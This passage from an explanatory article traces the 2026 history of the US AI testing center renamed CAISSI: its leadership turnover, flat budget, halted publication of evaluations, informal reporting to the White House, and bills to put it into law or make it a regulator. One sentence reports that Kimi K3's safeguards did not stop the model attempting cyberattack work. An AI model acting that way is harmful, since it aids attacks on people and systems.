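The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name by October 12. The new name added the word "advancing" and put innovation ahead of standards, whereas only replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

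The renaming left the center's duties essentially unchanged. The six tasks on NIST's page in November 2026 match Lutnick's list from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that "NIST staff" replaces two references to the Information Technology Laboratory. This may affect which colleagues the center works with on standards.

The office's next guidance document also used the new vocabulary for a familiar subject. On November 24, 2026, the office released a draft on measuring "SI-driven uplift", with comments due by February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In AI safety research, "uplift" usually means how much better people can do something, such as make a biological weapon, with a model than without it.

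## The directors after Kelly

After Kelly left, the office seems to have had no permanent director for fourteen months. When NIST briefed its advisory committee on March 27, 2026, Andrew Kane, whom NIST listed as chief of staff, introduced the center's work. At the same meeting, Boeckl (2026), in *NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT)*, listed the agency's leadership changes, including the acting head of semiconductor research, but named no director or acting director for the center.

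It is unclear who ran the center day to day in 2025. NIST had only an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, who became its deputy director in January 2025 and was to fill the top job until the Senate confirmed someone, according to NIST's *Our Leadership Team*. The center had no director of its own to argue for it in Washington, but it still did a good deal of technical work, including its evaluation of DeepSeek's models and much of its testing of AI agents.

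### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as director. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job.

The department's version came out first. On April 23, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), in the conservative news site the Daily Signal, reported that Commerce had selected Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

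According to a summary by MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, The Washington Post reported that Burns had been asked to resign and that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, also describes a director "hired and then fired within days". In a letter to Lutnick that August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Burns was fired four days into his tenure.

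These versions can be reconciled, since a new federal employee can start work before finishing the paperwork. According to a note on Mitchell's article, an earlier version described Burns as leaving the center, which is consistent with his having started. "Fired" is probably the better word, though some later accounts may just repeat the Post.

The reason is harder to establish because Commerce never gave one. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and by April the administration and Anthropic were in court. The timing makes the Post's explanation plausible. Khanna was more careful, writing that "many believe" hostility toward Anthropic, Burns's former employer, was behind the decision.

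Part of the Post's account is odd, because Burns's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Anthropic since December 2024, and it is hard to believe that the department hired him without knowing that. Perhaps Commerce wanted his expertise and the White House overruled the choice when it found out. This is a guess, but it would explain both the "different direction" and the speed.

Burns's appointment also raised an ordinary conflict-of-interest objection, unrelated to the Pentagon, because he would have gone almost directly from Anthropic to an office that tests its models. Kelly had made the opposite move a year earlier. Commerce could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, and nobody there publicly cited the conflict as a reason to drop him. The government did not shun Anthropic entirely. Mitchell noted a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, which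 Anthropic had made available to only about 40 organizations because of the model's hacking abilities.

Fall was a safer choice politically. Burns had come from the laboratories that build AI models, while Fall's experience was in managing government science. Fall had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, and had earlier held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office.

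### Fall's three months

On May 5, soon after Fall arrived, the center announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit new models for security testing before release. It already had arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reported that details of the new agreements disappeared from the center's website later that month without explanation. The center continued to work with all five companies, so the agreements seem to have survived.

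In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their offensive cyber capabilities, then lifted them after about two weeks. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said at the time that researchers at the center, which is part of the department, had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

On Monday, July 20, the department confirmed that Fall was resigning. It gave no reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

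In April, the department had called Fall "the next Director" and said nothing about a short stay. But if Raman was already looking at candidates, the department knew before July 20 that it would need someone. Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The department said publicly that Fall resigned, but its statements don't settle whether anyone forced him to.

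Johnson noted in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House had recently raised the center's standing by making it one of the main ways to judge which models represented a real jump in cyber and other capabilities. That makes the quick turnover more surprising.

Raman became acting director of the center while continuing to run NIST. The Senate had confirmed him on May 18, and he had taken office on June 30, three weeks before he took on the second job. He came from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, and his research was on atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing, according to NIST.

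The Commerce Department told Axios in July that it expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), a column from the body that coordinates American industrial standards, still listed Raman as head of both organizations on September 4. The Associated Press reported in November that there was no permanent leader, and no appointment seems to have followed by early December.

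### Money, publication and the White House

The center receives $10 million a year, the same amount Congress provided in 2024. Its British counterpart now gets about eight times as much, according to ABC News. The gap was probably somewhat narrower in 2024. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The center also lost staff in 2026, and it stopped publishing its assessments of how safely particular AI systems perform. As recently as July, it had published its evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and a joint evaluation with the British institute of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattack work. In late November, the center still released draft guidance on measuring uplift.

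Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about this on August 13. He was worried above all about Chinese propaganda. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for research on it, but Khanna cited reporting that the center's latest evaluations had left it out. He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of the center's documents on testing agreements and the blocking of its assessment reports, both reported in the press, and wanted answers by September 1. The plan told the center to publish such findings only "as appropriate", which gives the administration some discretion.

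Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. Reuters had reported in October that some of the agency's officials would move to the White House.

That autumn Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations, among others. By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. When asked about the center, the White House did not answer the specific questions and pointed to the force.

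Critics of the new reporting arrangement fear that political staff could change or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope for such institutions is that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" make policy for the public's benefit. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the center prominence and perhaps a larger budget.

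The second view has some merit. As the June 2026 framework had shown, a small office inside NIST had little chance against the intelligence agencies. Access to the president's staff might help, but there is no sign yet of more money.

The worry about independence is stronger because the center has stopped publishing its assessments. It was never formally independent of the administration, but outsiders could compare its reports with what companies and other testers found. No one has produced an example of a finding that the White House altered, though one would be very hard to find without published assessments.

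### Attempts to put the office into law

Bills to give the office a statutory basis date back to the previous Congress. According to Tech Policy Press, the House Science Committee approved one in September 2024 that would have created a center to keep the United States ahead in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The bill did not become law.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee tried again with the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The new bill's statement of purpose is nearly the same as the old one's but omits the words "robustness, resilience, and safety". The committee reports that it approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, which suggests that by then neither party objected to the office itself.

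The bill would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, changing the center's name again. It would authorize $20 million a year, twice the current budget, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said the center needed adequate funding, but Roll Call (2026) reported that members put off possible changes to the amount. The center could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at higher pay.

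The center's work would stay voluntary. The bill gives the director no power to regulate, and it bars government at every level from using what companies share with the center to regulate them. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

The bill would have done little about the troubles of 2026. The commerce secretary would appoint the director and could presumably remove one after four days, because the bill sets no fixed term and gives no protection from dismissal. Publishing evaluations would be optional. The section would expire after five years, so the office would be safer than it is now but not permanent.

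The same month, a bipartisan group of House members released a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had wanted to save the institute in 2025, had announced it as a way to make the center's evaluation work permanent. The draft would write the center into law, have the commerce secretary appoint its director, and override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would also have the center certify private auditors. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish reports on their models' risks and hire one of these auditors to check their compliance. The center would still not police the companies itself.

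Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

By December the debate had shifted from preserving a voluntary testing office to creating a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

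| Proposal | What it would mean for the existing office | Main power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts it into law for five years, under a new name | None |
| Great American AI Act | Puts it into law and has it certify auditors | Large developers must report on risks and hire an auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Creates a new regulator in the same department | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
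| MONITOR Act | Creates a new regulator in the same department | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Gives it regulatory powers by name, within a new system | Models must meet government standards; evaluators work inside companies |

The SAFE AI Act would change the existing office most. It would let the center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the center could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Kelly had described her institute as "not a regulatory organization", but this bill would make its successor a regulator. The center would also need far more than 30 people and $10 million, because the government would test the models itself. The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts leave the testing to independent organizations.

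The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.
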